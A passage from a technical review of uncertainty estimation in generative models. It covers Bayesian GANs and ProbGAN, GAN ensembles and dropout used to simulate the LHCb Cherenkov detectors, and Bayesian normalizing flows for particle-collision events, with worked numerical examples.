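Recent papers differ on whether to keep the decoders. *Curveball Steering* (2026) averages the pullback metric over an ensemble and adds a small constant to the diagonal. Because it averages each decoder's own metric, it omits the extra penalty for constant disagreement between decoders. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) calls the pullback metric computationally demanding and poorly calibrated to the region where the data lie. One option it describes reduces computation by evaluating the metric only at a set of central codes and interpolating between them.

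## The Bayesian GAN

Methods that sample the weights of a variational autoencoder rely on a lower bound on the likelihood. A GAN has neither a likelihood nor such a bound, so Bayes' rule does not apply directly to its weights. *Bayesian GAN* (Saatchi and Wilson, 2017) used the discriminator as a substitute for the missing likelihood.

### A discriminator in place of a likelihood

Saatchi and Wilson put one prior on the generator's weights θ_g and another on the discriminator's weights θ_d. They then defined a posterior for each network conditional on the other:

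p(θ_g | z, θ_d) ∝ Πᵢ D(G(zᵢ; θ_g); θ_d) · p(θ_g)

p(θ_d | z, X, θ_g) ∝ Πᵢ D(xᵢ; θ_d) · Πᵢ (1 − D(G(zᵢ; θ_g); θ_d)) · p(θ_d)

Here z is a batch of noise vectors, X is a batch of training examples, and D is the discriminator's probability that its input is real. The discriminator's formula is an ordinary classification likelihood, with real examples in one class and generated examples in the other. The generator's formula contains no training data, so the data affect the generator only through the discriminator.

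Suppose the discriminator gives one generator's three samples probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 of being real, and gives another generator's samples 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The products are 0.15 and 0.018, so with a flat prior the first generator is about eight times as probable. A generator that put all three samples at the point rated 0.9 would have a product of 0.73 and be more probable than either. The formula therefore doesn't penalize a collapsed generator until the discriminator learns to give that point a lower probability.

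Hirnschall (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Bayesian GANs with Log-Signatures for Uncertainty-Aware Credit Card Fraud Detection*, justifies the construction with a general rule for Bayesian updating, in which a loss takes the place of the negative log-likelihood:

p(θ | x) ∝ exp(−loss(θ, x)) · p(θ)

The rule makes each conditional a coherent update, but the scale of the loss is still a choice, because a user can draw any number of noise vectors, whereas a true likelihood counts each training example once. Saatchi and Wilson multiplied the sum of log D over a batch by N/n_g, where N is the number of training examples and n_g is the size of the noise batch. If two generators have average log D of −0.7 and −0.8, the difference over a batch of 64 is 6.4 nats, which makes the first about 600 times as probable as the second. Scaled to 50,000 examples, the difference is 5,000 nats, and only the first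 remains plausible. The spread between sampled generators therefore depends on the choice of scale as well as on the data.

The ordinary GAN is the point-estimate case of the Bayesian GAN. With flat priors, maximizing the two conditional posteriors in turn, instead of sampling from them, gives the usual alternating GAN training. The generator then maximizes log D, the common non-saturating objective, rather than minimizing log(1 − D) as in the original objective.

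### The sampling loop

Each conditional still depends on the particular noise batch. To remove this dependence, Saatchi and Wilson average over J batches:

p(θ_g | θ_d) ≈ (1/J) Σⱼ p(θ_g | zⱼ, θ_d)

They do the same for the discriminator. Samples come from stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with U, the height of the landscape, set to minus the logarithm of the conditional. In the image experiments, one iteration went as follows:

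1. Draw ten batches of 64 noise vectors.
2. Update each saved generator twice with the Hamiltonian rule, using gradients added up over the noise batches and the current discriminators.
3. Draw new noise and 64 training examples, and update the discriminators in the same way against the current generators.
4. Keep the updated weights as the new set of samples and repeat.

"Bayesian GAN" used a Gaussian prior with variance 10 on every weight. It used Adam, a standard optimizer, to speed up the first few thousand iterations. After 5,000 iterations, it began saving weights every 1,000 iterations.

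The formula for the noise average averages the conditionals, but the algorithm's loop adds the gradients of their logarithms, which amounts to multiplying the conditionals. Taken literally, ten noise batches and one discriminator raise the conditional to roughly the tenth power, which would make a Gaussian's standard deviation 3.2 times smaller.

*Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) raises the posterior of a small Bayesian GAN to a power η in a test on a toy distribution with one peak. The Bayesian setting is η = 1, and a very large η gives the ordinary GAN. Across four prior widths, the paper reports a shift from "warm" to "cold" posteriors (smaller to larger η) as the prior gets stronger. This suggests that η = 1 is not necessarily the best setting for a Bayesian GAN.

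### Toy data and few labels

In their first experiment, Saatchi and Wilson generated 100-dimensional points x = Az + ε, where z is two-dimensional, A is a random matrix and ε is slight noise. They describe the data as multimodal, but a single matrix A gives one Gaussian cloud, so they presumably combined several. They projected the samples to two dimensions and estimated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between generated and true data. The ordinary GAN missed some modes, and its divergence eventually began to rise during training. The Bayesian GAN covered all the modes, came much closer to the true distribution, and still performed well in 500 dimensions.

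The sampled generator weights also formed several clusters, which Saatchi and Wilson interpret as distinct modes of the posterior. The clusters are weak evidence that the generators differ, because swapping two hidden units changes a network's weights but not its outputs.

On handwritten digits, six generators sampled from the posterior each produced a visibly different writing style, while six separate training runs of a DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN for images, all produced much the same style.

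The main experiments tested semi-supervised classification, in which only a few training images have labels. The discriminator outputs K + 1 probabilities, one for each of K real classes and one for generated images. It learns the classes from the labelled images and what real images look like from the unlabelled ones. To classify a new image, the method averages the predictions of the sampled discriminators.

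The baselines were a classifier trained only on the labelled images, a DCGAN, a Wasserstein GAN (whose discriminator outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability) and an ensemble of ten DCGANs, each trained on a random 80% of the data. The table gives test errors in percent for the smallest and largest numbers of labels. The ± values are two standard deviations over ten random choices of the labelled images.

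| Data | Labels | Labelled images only | DCGAN | Wasserstein GAN | Ten DCGANs | Bayesian GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | – | 18.2 | 16.9 | 10.9 ± 5.6 | 14.3 ± 4.9 |
| MNIST | 200 | – | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 63.4 | 58.2 | 57.1 | 31.1 ± 2.5 | 32.7 ± 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 47.2 | 29.3 | 27.4 | 25.5 ± 2.4 | 21.1 ± 2.5 |
| SVHN | 500 | 53.5 | 31.2 | 29.4 | 27.1 ± 2.2 | 22.5 ± 3.2 |
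| SVHN | 4,000 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 14.0 ± 1.4 | 8.7 ± 1.8 |
| CelebA | 1,000 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 51.2 | 47.3 ± 3.5 | 33.4 ± 4.7 |
| CelebA | 8,000 | 31.1 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 26.4 ± 1.1 | 25.3 ± 2.4 |

CelebA is a set of celebrity faces, which the classifiers had to sort into 32 classes defined by five yes-or-no attributes, such as glasses or blond hair. Across four datasets with four label counts each, the Bayesian GAN had the lowest error in 11 of the 16 settings, and the ensemble had the lowest in the other five, mostly with few labels. The Bayesian GAN's clearest gains were on house numbers, where it had the lowest error at every label count. It took two to four times as long per epoch as one DCGAN, but the ensemble took two to four times as long as the Bayesian GAN. The DCGAN baseline also needed stabilizing tricks that the Bayesian GAN did not. Saatchi and Wilson concede that some sampled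 generators still collapse.

These experiments measure how varied the samples are and how few labels a classifier needs. Neither property depends on whether the spread between generators is the right size, and the classification results use only the sampled discriminators. A calibration test would draw many training sets from a known distribution, train a Bayesian GAN on each, and check how often its intervals contain the true value of some quantity, such as the share of outputs above a threshold. Saatchi and Wilson did not run such a test.

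### Two conditionals without a joint distribution

Alternately sampling from two conditional distributions is a standard way to sample from their joint distribution, if one exists. *Bayesian Modelling and Monte Carlo Inference for GAN* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves that no such joint distribution exists for a Bayesian GAN with a min-max objective, in which the generator minimizes exactly what the discriminator maximizes.

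Call the shared objective L(θ_g, θ_d). One conditional then contains exp(L) and the other exp(−L). If a joint distribution p existed, its square would be

p(θ_g, θ_d)² = p(θ_g | θ_d) p(θ_d) · p(θ_d | θ_g) p(θ_g)

The two exponentials cancel, leaving a function of θ_g times a function of θ_d. The two sets of weights would therefore be independent, and L would be a sum of one term for the generator and one for the discriminator. No useful GAN objective has that form, because the best discriminator would be the same for every generator.

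The contradiction appears even when the generator has only two settings, A and B, and the discriminator has only two, a and b. Suppose the generator's update picks the matching letter 90% of the time, and the discriminator's update picks the other letter 90% of the time. The generator's rule requires matching pairs to be nine times as probable as mismatched ones, while the discriminator's rule requires the reverse. The sampler still runs, but 90% of pairs match after each generator update and 90% are mismatched after each discriminator update, so the recorded distribution depends on whether samples are recorded after the generator's update or the discriminator's.

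The formulas of Saatchi and Wilson use the non-saturating objective, so this proof does not cover them, but they fail a more general test. Two conditionals can share a joint distribution only if their ratio is a function of θ_g times a function of θ_d. The logarithm of the ratio here includes the average of log[D/(1 − D)] over generated samples, which would have to be a function of θ_g plus a function of θ_d. The difference in this average between any two generators would then be the same for every discriminator, which is not true of trained discriminators.

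He et al. found a further problem with the fixed prior. Suppose the data are coin flips that land on 1 with probability λ, one generator always outputs 0, and another always outputs 1. The correct mixture uses the second generator with probability λ. If the sampler reaches this mixture, real and generated data look the same, so the distribution over discriminators returns to its prior. The next distribution over generators then depends only on the two priors, not on λ, so the sampler generally moves away from the correct mixture.

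### ProbGAN

He, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *ProbGAN*, replaced the fixed prior on the generator with the generator distribution from the previous step:

q_g⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾(θ_g) ∝ exp(J_g(θ_g; D⁽ᵗ⁾)) · q_g⁽ᵗ⁾(θ_g)

q_d⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾(θ_d) ∝ exp(J_d(θ_d; p⁽ᵗ⁾))

J_g and J_d are the two networks' objectives, D⁽ᵗ⁾ is the average output of the current discriminators, and p⁽ᵗ⁾ is the mixture of all current generators' outputs. The discriminators have a flat prior. When the mixture equals the data distribution, the average discriminator is constant, so the first factor is the same for every generator and q_g does not change. He and colleagues proved that, under a mild symmetry condition, every generator distribution whose mixture equals the data distribution is an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

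In a toy problem with ten possible outcomes, where every update can be computed exactly, ProbGAN converged to the true distribution, while the Bayesian GAN got stuck without reaching it. On synthetic data with ten modes in 100 dimensions, all samples from both methods lay close to a mode, compared with 74 to 86% of samples from ordinary GANs. However, the Bayesian GAN missed one mode when trained with the min-max objective.

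They also trained ten generators per method on CIFAR-10. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features an image classifier extracts from real and generated images (lower is better).

| Objective | DCGAN | Bayesian GAN | ProbGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 35.57 | 29.87 | 24.60 |
| Non-saturating | 27.68 | 24.32 | 23.55 |
| Wasserstein | 28.31 | 29.87 | 27.46 |
| Least-squares | 29.11 | 29.19 | 26.90 |

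He et al. see the Bayesian GAN's weaker results with min-max objectives as support for their incompatibility proof. The evidence is mixed, because the ordinary DCGAN also did worst with the min-max objective. The non-saturating conditionals are also incompatible, yet they gave the Bayesian GAN its best result. ProbGAN's lead over the Bayesian GAN was also small on larger datasets, with scores of 27.69 and 29.68 respectively on ImageNet.

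ProbGAN is a better-founded way to train many generators, but their spread is harder to interpret as epistemic uncertainty. Its recursion expands to a sum of J_g over all past steps, so the distribution can keep narrowing as training continues, whereas a weight posterior should narrow only with more data. Unlike Bayesian inference, ProbGAN is designed so that the mixture of generators matches the data, and each generator may cover only part of it. In the coin example with λ = ½, the correct mixture contains one generator with mean 0 and one with mean 1. The law of total variance then attributes the whole variance of ¼ to disagreement between models, although all of it comes from the data.

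### Wind, solar power and later uses

In *Bayesian Renewables Scenario Generation via Deep Generative Networks*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2018) used a Bayesian GAN to generate possible days of wind and solar output for planning power grids. They trained two generators on a mix of wind and solar records that covered seven years and were cut into 24-hour samples. One generator learned wind and the other solar, while an ordinary GAN produced blends of the two. When they mixed data from 24 wind farms in Texas and 24 in North Dakota, the generators only partly separated the two groups. Four generators trained on Texas wind alone specialized, with one producing calm days and another producing high output with frequent sharp changes.

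This variety is useful to a grid planner, but it reflects variation in the weather, not uncertainty about the model. Chen and colleagues judged the scenarios by their diversity and correlations, but did not test whether calm days appeared with the right frequency. Their Wasserstein objective is also a min-max objective, so the incompatibility proof applies directly.

Little work from 2025 and 2026 builds on the Bayesian GAN, and what exists is small. Hirnschall used the same sampler to detect card fraud in simulated transactions. With 2,595 labelled examples, the Bayesian GAN had a cross-entropy of 0.032, against 0.051 for an ordinary network of the same design. With 25,946, both scored 0.020. Cross-entropy penalizes confident errors, so it is closer to a test of uncertainty than accuracy is. None of the seven baselines is a version of the GAN with fixed weights, so the gain with fewer labels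 may come from the unlabelled data instead of the averaging over weights.

Valizadeh, Tuo and Caverlee (2025) replaced sampling with mean-field variational inference in *BI-DCGAN*. They proved that random weights increase the variance of the outputs, but only for a generator with a single linear layer whose average weights equal those of the ordinary GAN. Any noise added to the weights would have this effect, whether or not it reflects uncertainty. BI-DCGAN's outputs varied more than a DCGAN's on four image datasets. On MNIST, the largest eigenvalue of the outputs' covariance matrix was 26.3, compared with 11.4 for the DCGAN. They did not compare these values with those of real images, so the extra variance could be an improvement or an overshoot.

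In *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis*, Nasution, Elliot and Allmendinger (2026) used SWAG, the method that Glazunov and Zarras had applied to autoencoders, to fit a Gaussian to the generator weights of a GAN that produces tables of personal records. They tested it on seven datasets, five of them censuses. The synthetic records were on average 3 to 7% more useful for statistical analysis than those of the same GAN with fixed weights. A reimplemented Bayesian GAN with 20 sampled sets of weights mostly did worse than the fixed-weight GAN.

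Using more posterior samples per record generally made the data less useful and raised the risk of disclosing personal information. This may be because the procedure averages the outputs of several generators for the same noise vector, which blends records instead of drawing each one from a single generator. The evaluation covers usefulness and privacy, but not whether the Gaussian over the weights has the right width.

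## An ensemble of GANs that simulates a particle detector

*Generative models uncertainty estimation* (Anderlini, Chimpoesh and colleagues, 2022) compared the spread between generators with their error, which the Bayesian GAN experiments did not do. It made the comparison for a GAN that simulates part of LHCb, one of the four main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider.

### Five numbers per particle

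LHCb physicists study particles that contain beauty or charm quarks, and they need simulated collisions to interpret what they measure. *Machine learning in LHCb Simulation* (Mazurek, 2025) reports that simulation takes more than 90% of the experiment's computing resources. One of the most computationally demanding steps is simulating the two ring-imaging Cherenkov (RICH) detectors, which help identify particles by their mass. A charged particle emits a cone of light when it crosses a material faster than light travels in that material. The angle of the cone depends on the particle's speed, and speed and momentum together give its mass. A detailed simulation has to follow the photons through diffraction and absorption, and also follow low-energy secondary electrons.

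Physicists mostly use a summary of the result, which consists of five numbers for each particle track. Software computes the log-likelihood of the observed light if the particle is a kaon, a proton, a muon, an electron or a particle too slow to emit light, and subtracts from each the log-likelihood if it is a pion, the most common kind. A kaon value of 5 means that the light is e⁵ ≈ 150 times as probable if the particle is a kaon as if it is a pion.

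The GAN, which goes back to *Fast Data-Driven Simulation of Cherenkov Detectors Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), generates the five numbers directly, without simulating the light. The generator takes the particle's momentum, its pseudorapidity (a measure of the angle to the beam), the number of tracks in the collision and random noise. It is trained on real calibration samples, so it doesn't inherit the errors of the detailed simulation. But these samples cover only some combinations of momentum and angle, and physicists also need simulated particles with other combinations.

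In *Towards Reliable Neural Generative Modeling of Detectors*, Anderlini, Barbetti and colleagues (2022) trained the GAN on simulated muons from some decays and tested it on muons from a decay missing from the training set. The histograms matched well, but the share of low-momentum muons above a strict threshold on the muon value differed between the GAN and the detailed simulation by up to 50%. They expected more training data and a larger model to reduce this difference.

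### The Cramér GAN

LHCb uses a Cramér GAN, which compares real outputs X with generated outputs Y by the energy distance:

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws. Suppose the real data are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A generator that always outputs 0 has a distance of 2 · ½ − ½ − 0 = ½, and one that outputs 0 and 1 equally often has a distance of 2 · ½ − ½ − ½ = 0.

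The discriminator D turns each output into a vector, and the network compares distances between these vectors. With y_r for a real example, y_g for a generated one and y′_g for a second generated one, the loss is

f(y) = ‖D(y) − D(y′_g)‖ − ‖D(y)‖,  L = f(y_r) − f(y_g)

The generator minimizes L and the discriminator maximizes it, with a penalty that keeps f from becoming too steep.

### Dropout with a fixed mask

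To estimate uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, Anderlini and colleagues put a dropout layer after every fully connected layer of the generator and kept dropout active after training. They tried several kinds of dropout and found that a structured version, which switches off a unit together with its neighbours, gave better uncertainties than switching off single units.

A GAN, unlike a classifier, needs its dropout masks (the patterns of units switched off) held fixed across a batch, because its outputs vary even without dropout. If 8% of pions pass a threshold with one mask and 12% with another, giving every particle its own random mask blends the two rates. A sample of 100,000 pions then gives 10%, and repeated samples agree to within about 0.1 percentage points, which hides the difference between the masks. Anderlini and colleagues therefore drew one set of masks and used it for the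 whole batch, so that each mask acts as a separate generator with its own pass rate.

Dropout also changes the model whose uncertainty it is supposed to measure. It reduces variance but can add bias. Anderlini and colleagues suspected that it had restrained their network too much, because the network's errors on the muon variable were larger than the ensemble's.

### Generators trained to differ

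The alternative is an ensemble of GANs, which needs something to make its members differ. Bagging, a common choice, trains each member on a random sample of the data drawn with replacement. Each sample contains on average only 63% of the distinct examples, which makes every member worse. The members also become more alike as the dataset grows. This is reasonable for inputs that resemble the training data, but more data from the same region adds no knowledge about other regions.

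Anderlini and colleagues instead added a reward for disagreement to the generator's loss:

L_G = f(y_r) − f(y_g) − α ‖D(y_g) − D(y_∪g)‖

Here y_∪g comes from the pooled outputs of all the generators. The generator minimizes L_G, so a larger distance from the pool lowers its loss, and α sets how much this counts. Training has three stages:

1. Train several GANs with the ordinary loss, α = 0.
2. Replace each generator's weights with new random ones, keep the trained discriminators, and set α to 10.
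3. Train generators and discriminators together with the new loss, while α falls gradually to 0.

Keeping the trained discriminators made the generators more varied. By the end of training, the reward is gone and each generator trains on the ordinary objective. Anderlini and colleagues see this as the method's main advantage over heuristics that permanently disturb the training. The ensemble searches for solutions that differ as much as possible but each fit the data without bias.

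They describe the end point of each generator as a local minimum of the original problem, which is optimistic for a GAN. Wang, Zhang and van de Weijer (2016), in *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks*, noticed that a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 produced visibly different images from the same noise after 72 and 73 passes through the data, long after the quality had stopped improving. Part of the difference between members may therefore depend on when training stopped. There is also no reason to expect a deliberate search for different solutions to produce a spread of the right size. A weight posterior would count each solution in proportion to its probability, but here the spread depends on the starting value of α and how quickly it falls.

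### Pooling the members or comparing them

Wang and colleagues had also used the fact that a GAN's generator keeps changing during training, but for a different purpose: to cover parts of the data that a single generator misses. They combined generators from different moments of one training run into a "self-ensemble" and drew each new image from a randomly chosen member. To measure coverage, they took each CIFAR-10 test image and found the nearest of 10,000 generated images, using the features of an image classifier. The same distance measured with real training images served as the lowest a generator could be expected to reach. The excess over that distance was about 40% smaller with eight generators than with one, although most of the gain came from the first four.

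Two generators from one training run did about as well as two GANs trained separately, doing better in five of ten repeats and worse in four. A cascade, in which a second GAN trains on the images that the first models badly, did worse than the separate GANs in nine of ten repeats. *Ensembles of GANs for synthetic training data generation* (2021) later found that two or three GANs were enough to cover all 25 clusters of points in a toy problem.

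These ensembles do not estimate uncertainty. As in ProbGAN, each generator may cover only part of the data, so generators can disagree because the data are varied. At LHCb every generator should reproduce the whole distribution, so any disagreement counts as error. The physicists must then separate this error from the variation that each generator correctly produces.

### Distilling the spread into one model

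Running many generators for each particle would give up much of the speed that the GAN was supposed to provide. Anderlini and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict the ensemble's disagreement, a step called distillation. It rests on a simple fact. If Y₁ and Y₂ are independent draws with the same mean and variance, then

E[(Y₁ − Y₂)²] = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₂) = 2 Var(Y)

so half the mean squared difference is the variance, and nobody has to compute the mean. For fixed momentum, angle and number of tracks, written X, two draws from a single reference generator give the variance of the distribution that this generator has learned. Two draws from independently chosen members of the ensemble give a larger variance, which also includes the differences between members. The law of total variance says that these parts add up:

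Var_total(Y|X) = Var_pdf(Y|X) + Var_train(Y|X)

Var_pdf is the aleatoric part of the variance, and Var_train is the part due to training. For example, an ensemble of two generators might, for some X, produce kaon values with means 10 and 14, each with variance 9. Two draws from the same generator have a mean squared difference of 18, and half of that is Var_pdf = 9. Two draws from independently chosen members come from the same generator half the time, with a mean squared difference of 18, and from different generators half the time, with a mean squared difference of 18 + 4² = 34. The average is 26, and half of that is the total variance, 13. Subtracting gives Var_train = 13 − 9 = 4, so the uncertainty from training is 2, the distance of each mean from their average.

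If the two draws always come from different members, the result is 17 − 9 = 8 instead, and the uncertainty is 2.8. The difference is whether the variance is computed by dividing by the number of models or by one fewer, which changes it by a factor of two when there are two models.

In practice, one regression model f_r learns to predict the squared difference of two reference draws from X, and another, f_e, does the same for two ensemble draws. A single squared difference is a very noisy target, but a model that minimizes squared error converges to the average, which is what the formula needs:

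σ_syst(X) = √(½ f_e(X) − ½ f_r(X))

The regression uses only generated outputs, so it can be trained for any X, including regions without data, as Anderlini and colleagues point out in slides from April 2022. After training, simulating each particle requires one generator and the regression models.

Subtraction makes the estimate unreliable where the generators nearly agree. If the distribution has variance 9 and the true training uncertainty is 0.3, the method must recover a variance of 0.09, and a 1% error in f_r is just as large. The method also assumes that members differ in their means but have about the same width as the reference. Suppose both generators have mean 10, but one has variance 9 and the other 16, so the ensemble variance is 12.5. With the narrower one as reference, the method finds a training variance of 3.5 even though the means agree. With the wider one, it finds −3.5,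 which has no real square root.

### Test with familiar momenta and angles

Anderlini and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimate on a number that physicists need for their analyses. They chose a threshold on the kaon value that 90% of real kaons pass, then computed the fraction of pions that also pass and would be mistaken for kaons. They did the same for muons. The uncertainty estimate is good if the pion fraction in real data lies inside the stated band in 68% of bins.

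A symmetrical uncertainty in the output gives this fraction unequal upward and downward errors. For example, if the kaon values of pions have mean −10 and standard deviation 8, 10.6% of them pass a threshold of 0. Moving every value up by 2 raises this to 15.9%, and moving every value down by 2 lowers it to 6.7%, so the upward error is 5.3 points and the downward error is 3.9. The slides therefore give the pion fraction separate upward and downward errors.

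In the easier of two tests, they split the data at random into 2 million training examples and 1 million test examples, so both sets covered the same momenta and angles. With both dropout and the ensemble, the real fraction lay inside the band for most bins in momentum. The target was 68%, but "most" could describe coverage of 55%, which would mean the bands are too narrow, or 95%, which would mean they are too wide. With 20 independent bins, chance alone moves the coverage by about 10 points.

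The test network was also smaller than the production network, with five layers instead of ten, according to a poster of the same title by Anderlini, Chimpoesh and colleagues (2021).

### Test beyond the training region

For the harder test, they cut the plane of momentum and pseudorapidity with straight lines into ten bands. They trained on bands 0 to 4, with 947,933 examples, and tested on bands 5 to 9, with 523,917. They evaluated 101,917 examples from each band, so the statistical error of a pion fraction near 10% would be about 0.1 percentage points. Any larger gap between the GAN and the data comes from the model.

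In the training bands, the generators agreed with each other and with the data. Outside those bands, the uncertainty grew with distance, and the ensemble's was larger than dropout's. In band 9, the farthest, the generators differed visibly from one another. But for both methods, the uncertainty in the last bands was too small to account for the error.

With the muon threshold, the pion fraction continued the trend of the training bands, and the uncertainty bands usually contained the true value. With the kaon threshold, the fraction fell through the first half of the test bands and then began to rise, and the generators failed to predict this change.

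Disagreement between the generators cannot be used to predict such a turn, because it only measures how differently they continue the same data. Suppose the pion fraction falls by one point per band in training and reaches 10% in band 4. Three generators fit this well but continue with slopes of −0.8, −1.0 and −1.2 points per band, so in band 9 they give 6%, 5% and 4%. Their mean is 5% and their standard deviation is 0.8 points. If the true fraction turns in band 7 and climbs back to 9% by band 9, the error is 4 points, five times the standard deviation. More generators would give a better estimate of how much the slopes vary, but nothing in the training data would make them turn upwards. Anderlini and colleagues write that predicting a qualitative change of this kind requires knowledge from outside the training data, such as the physics of the detector.

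The reward for disagreement is only a partial remedy because the training inputs all come from the familiar region, where the generators must end up agreeing anyway. The reward term contains no real data, so it could also be computed for momenta and angles outside that region. This would widen the bands there, but by an amount that depends on α, and the data could not determine the right amount.

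Dropout's narrower bands fit a more general finding. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, trained small networks on points from a wavy curve with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network gave wider intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while dropout gave about the same width everywhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different random seeds made the intervals widen where data were scarce, because separately trained networks differ most there. The networks had only two hidden layers, and Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects the method. At LHCb, dropout's uncertainties did grow outside the training region, but not enough.

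### Later work on the same detector

A group at the Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica has since tried to replace dropout with feature densities. The method runs the training data through the network, records the activations of one or more inner layers, and estimates a density p_d for each activation. A new input with activations f_d gets the score

H = −Σ_d ln p_d(f_d)

which is high when the activations are rare in training. If two activations have densities 0.4 and 0.4, H is 1.8, and if they have 0.4 and 0.1, H is 3.2.

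Arce Morales and Pastor Barrientos (2024), in *Estimación de Incertidumbre de redes generativas antagónicas (GAN) para simular datos*, a student project report, compared this with 300 dropout passes per input. They sorted 100,000 test examples into ten bins by uncertainty and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between real and generated outputs in each bin. A useful uncertainty should rise with that distance. These are the preliminary correlations:

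| Output | Dropout | Feature densities |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Kaon | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Muon | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Proton | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Below threshold | 0.51 | 0.97 |

With only ten points, a correlation beyond ±0.63 arises by chance about once in twenty tries, so none of the dropout values is clearly different from zero. The comparison is somewhat unfair to dropout because its two highest bins held fewer than 20 examples each, which made their distances unreliable. The published article, *Uncertainty Quantification for a Cramér Generative Adversarial Network-Based Simulation* (Ugalde Green, Arce Morales and colleagues, 2026), makes the more modest claim that the scores from feature densities are comparable to those from dropout and take about a tenth of the computing.

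The two scores also have different uses. Dropout gives a separate uncertainty for each of the five outputs, in that output's units, so a physicist can turn it into an error on the pion fraction. Feature densities give one unitless number per input. That number could mark the region of the kaon turn as unfamiliar whichever way the trend went, but a physicist could not use it to work out how large the error there is. Marking unfamiliar inputs may be enough for now. Anderlini and colleagues wrote in their slides that an uncertainty to plug into an analysis was the ideal, but that realistically the field was still asking "can we use this model with these input data?" The Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica has a project running to the end of 2026 to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in the same GAN.

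Meanwhile LHCb's fast simulation framework, Lamarr, uses GANs for particle identification and cuts the processor time of the simulation phase by a factor of about a hundred. Mazurek says it was validated by comparing its distributions with those of the standard simulation for selected decays. This can find errors where a detailed simulation exists, but it does not give an uncertainty for a new kind of particle or decay.

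Dropout remains the easy choice outside physics. *Generative adversarial networks with Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses a dropout rate of 0.2 and 100 passes per signal to generate vibration signals for the structural monitoring of a Hawk T1A aircraft. *Epistemic Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) avoids using multiple models. Its discriminator outputs belief functions, which can leave part of the belief uncommitted between "real" and "generated", and its generator predicts a similar quantity for each pixel. It had better image quality and more variety than a DCGAN on three image datasets, but those measures don't test whether the stated uncertainty matches the error.

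## Bayesian and heteroscedastic flows for particle collisions

The GAN at LHCb does not compute a density, so Anderlini and colleagues had to estimate its uncertainty from differences between generated outputs. A normalizing flow gives a density for every input, and a group at Heidelberg University has used this to put an error bar on the density, p(x) ± σ(x). The group's flows generate events, each of which lists the energies and directions of the particles leaving one simulated collision.

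A flow trained on 10,000 events can generate ten million. Without an error bar, a user who has only the ten million cannot tell how small the training set was. Training many flows and comparing them would recover this information, but Bellagente, Haußmann and colleagues (2021) consider it too computationally demanding for most applications. In *Understanding Event-Generation Networks via Uncertainties*, they instead trained one flow with a probability distribution over its weights.

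### A Gaussian for every weight

Their flow is a chain of coupling layers, the building block that Glow also uses. Each layer splits its input u into halves u₁ and u₂ and transforms them in turn:

x₁ = u₁ · exp(s₂(u₂)) + t₂(u₂)

x₂ = u₂ · exp(s₁(x₁)) + t₁(x₁)

The functions s and t are small neural networks that compute a scale and a shift, and they never have to be inverted. To recover u₁ and u₂ from x₁ and x₂, one computes s₁ and t₁ from x₁, solves the lower equation for u₂, and then solves the upper one for u₁. The layer changes a small volume by the product of all the exponentials, so the density is easy to compute.

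In the Bayesian flow, mean-field variational inference gives every weight in s and t its own Gaussian distribution. Suppose u₁ is 0.5, the shift is 0.3, and one draw of the weights gives a scale exponent of 0.2. Then x₁ is 0.91 and the volume factor is 1.22. If another draw gives the same shift but an exponent of 0.25, x₁ is 0.94 and the volume factor is 1.28. Each draw is therefore a complete flow with its own density.

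Training minimizes

L = KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)) − Σₙ E_θ[log p(xₙ|θ)]

where q(θ) is the product of all the Gaussians, p(θ) is a Gaussian prior of width 1, and the sum runs over the training events. The sum grows with the number of events and the KL term does not. With few events the prior therefore keeps the weights uncertain, and with many events the likelihood can force the Gaussians to become narrow. Bellagente and colleagues varied the width of the prior by several orders of magnitude without a significant effect on the results.

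After training, repeated draws of the weights give the density and its uncertainty:

p(x) = E_θ[p(x|θ)],  σ²(x) = E_θ[(p(x|θ) − p(x))²]

Physicists usually look at a histogram of one quantity, such as an energy, and the flow has no formula for that quantity's density. They therefore draw one set of weights, generate 100,000 to a million events, fill a histogram, and repeat this with new weights until they have 30 to 50 histograms. The mean and standard deviation of each bin across the histograms give the density and its uncertainty.

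### The ramp

Bellagente and colleagues first tested the method on a ramp density, p(x, y) = 2x on the unit square. They trained a flow with 20 coupling blocks and about 75,000 trainable weights on 300,000 points. The flow reproduced the ramp well, and the error band covered the remaining deviations. The relative uncertainty fell with rising x, as expected where data are more plentiful, but the absolute uncertainty had a minimum near x = 0.45.

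A histogram would not have one, because the number of points in a bin fluctuates by its square root. The absolute uncertainty therefore grows steadily along the ramp and is three times as large at x = 0.9 as at x = 0.1.

The minimum makes sense if the flow behaves like someone who fits a straight line. A line ax + b on the interval from 0 to 1 must have an area of 1, which fixes b and leaves only the slope:

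p(x) = a(x − ½) + 1

Every such line passes through the point x = ½, p = 1. An error Δa in the slope turns the line around that point, so

σ(x) ≈ |x − ½| · Δa

The fit to the flow's uncertainty gave an error of about 4% on the slope, or Δa = 0.08 for a slope of 2. The points x = 0.1 and x = 0.9 are both 0.4 from the middle, so σ = 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032 at each. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so σ is 16% of the density at the first point and 1.8% at the second.

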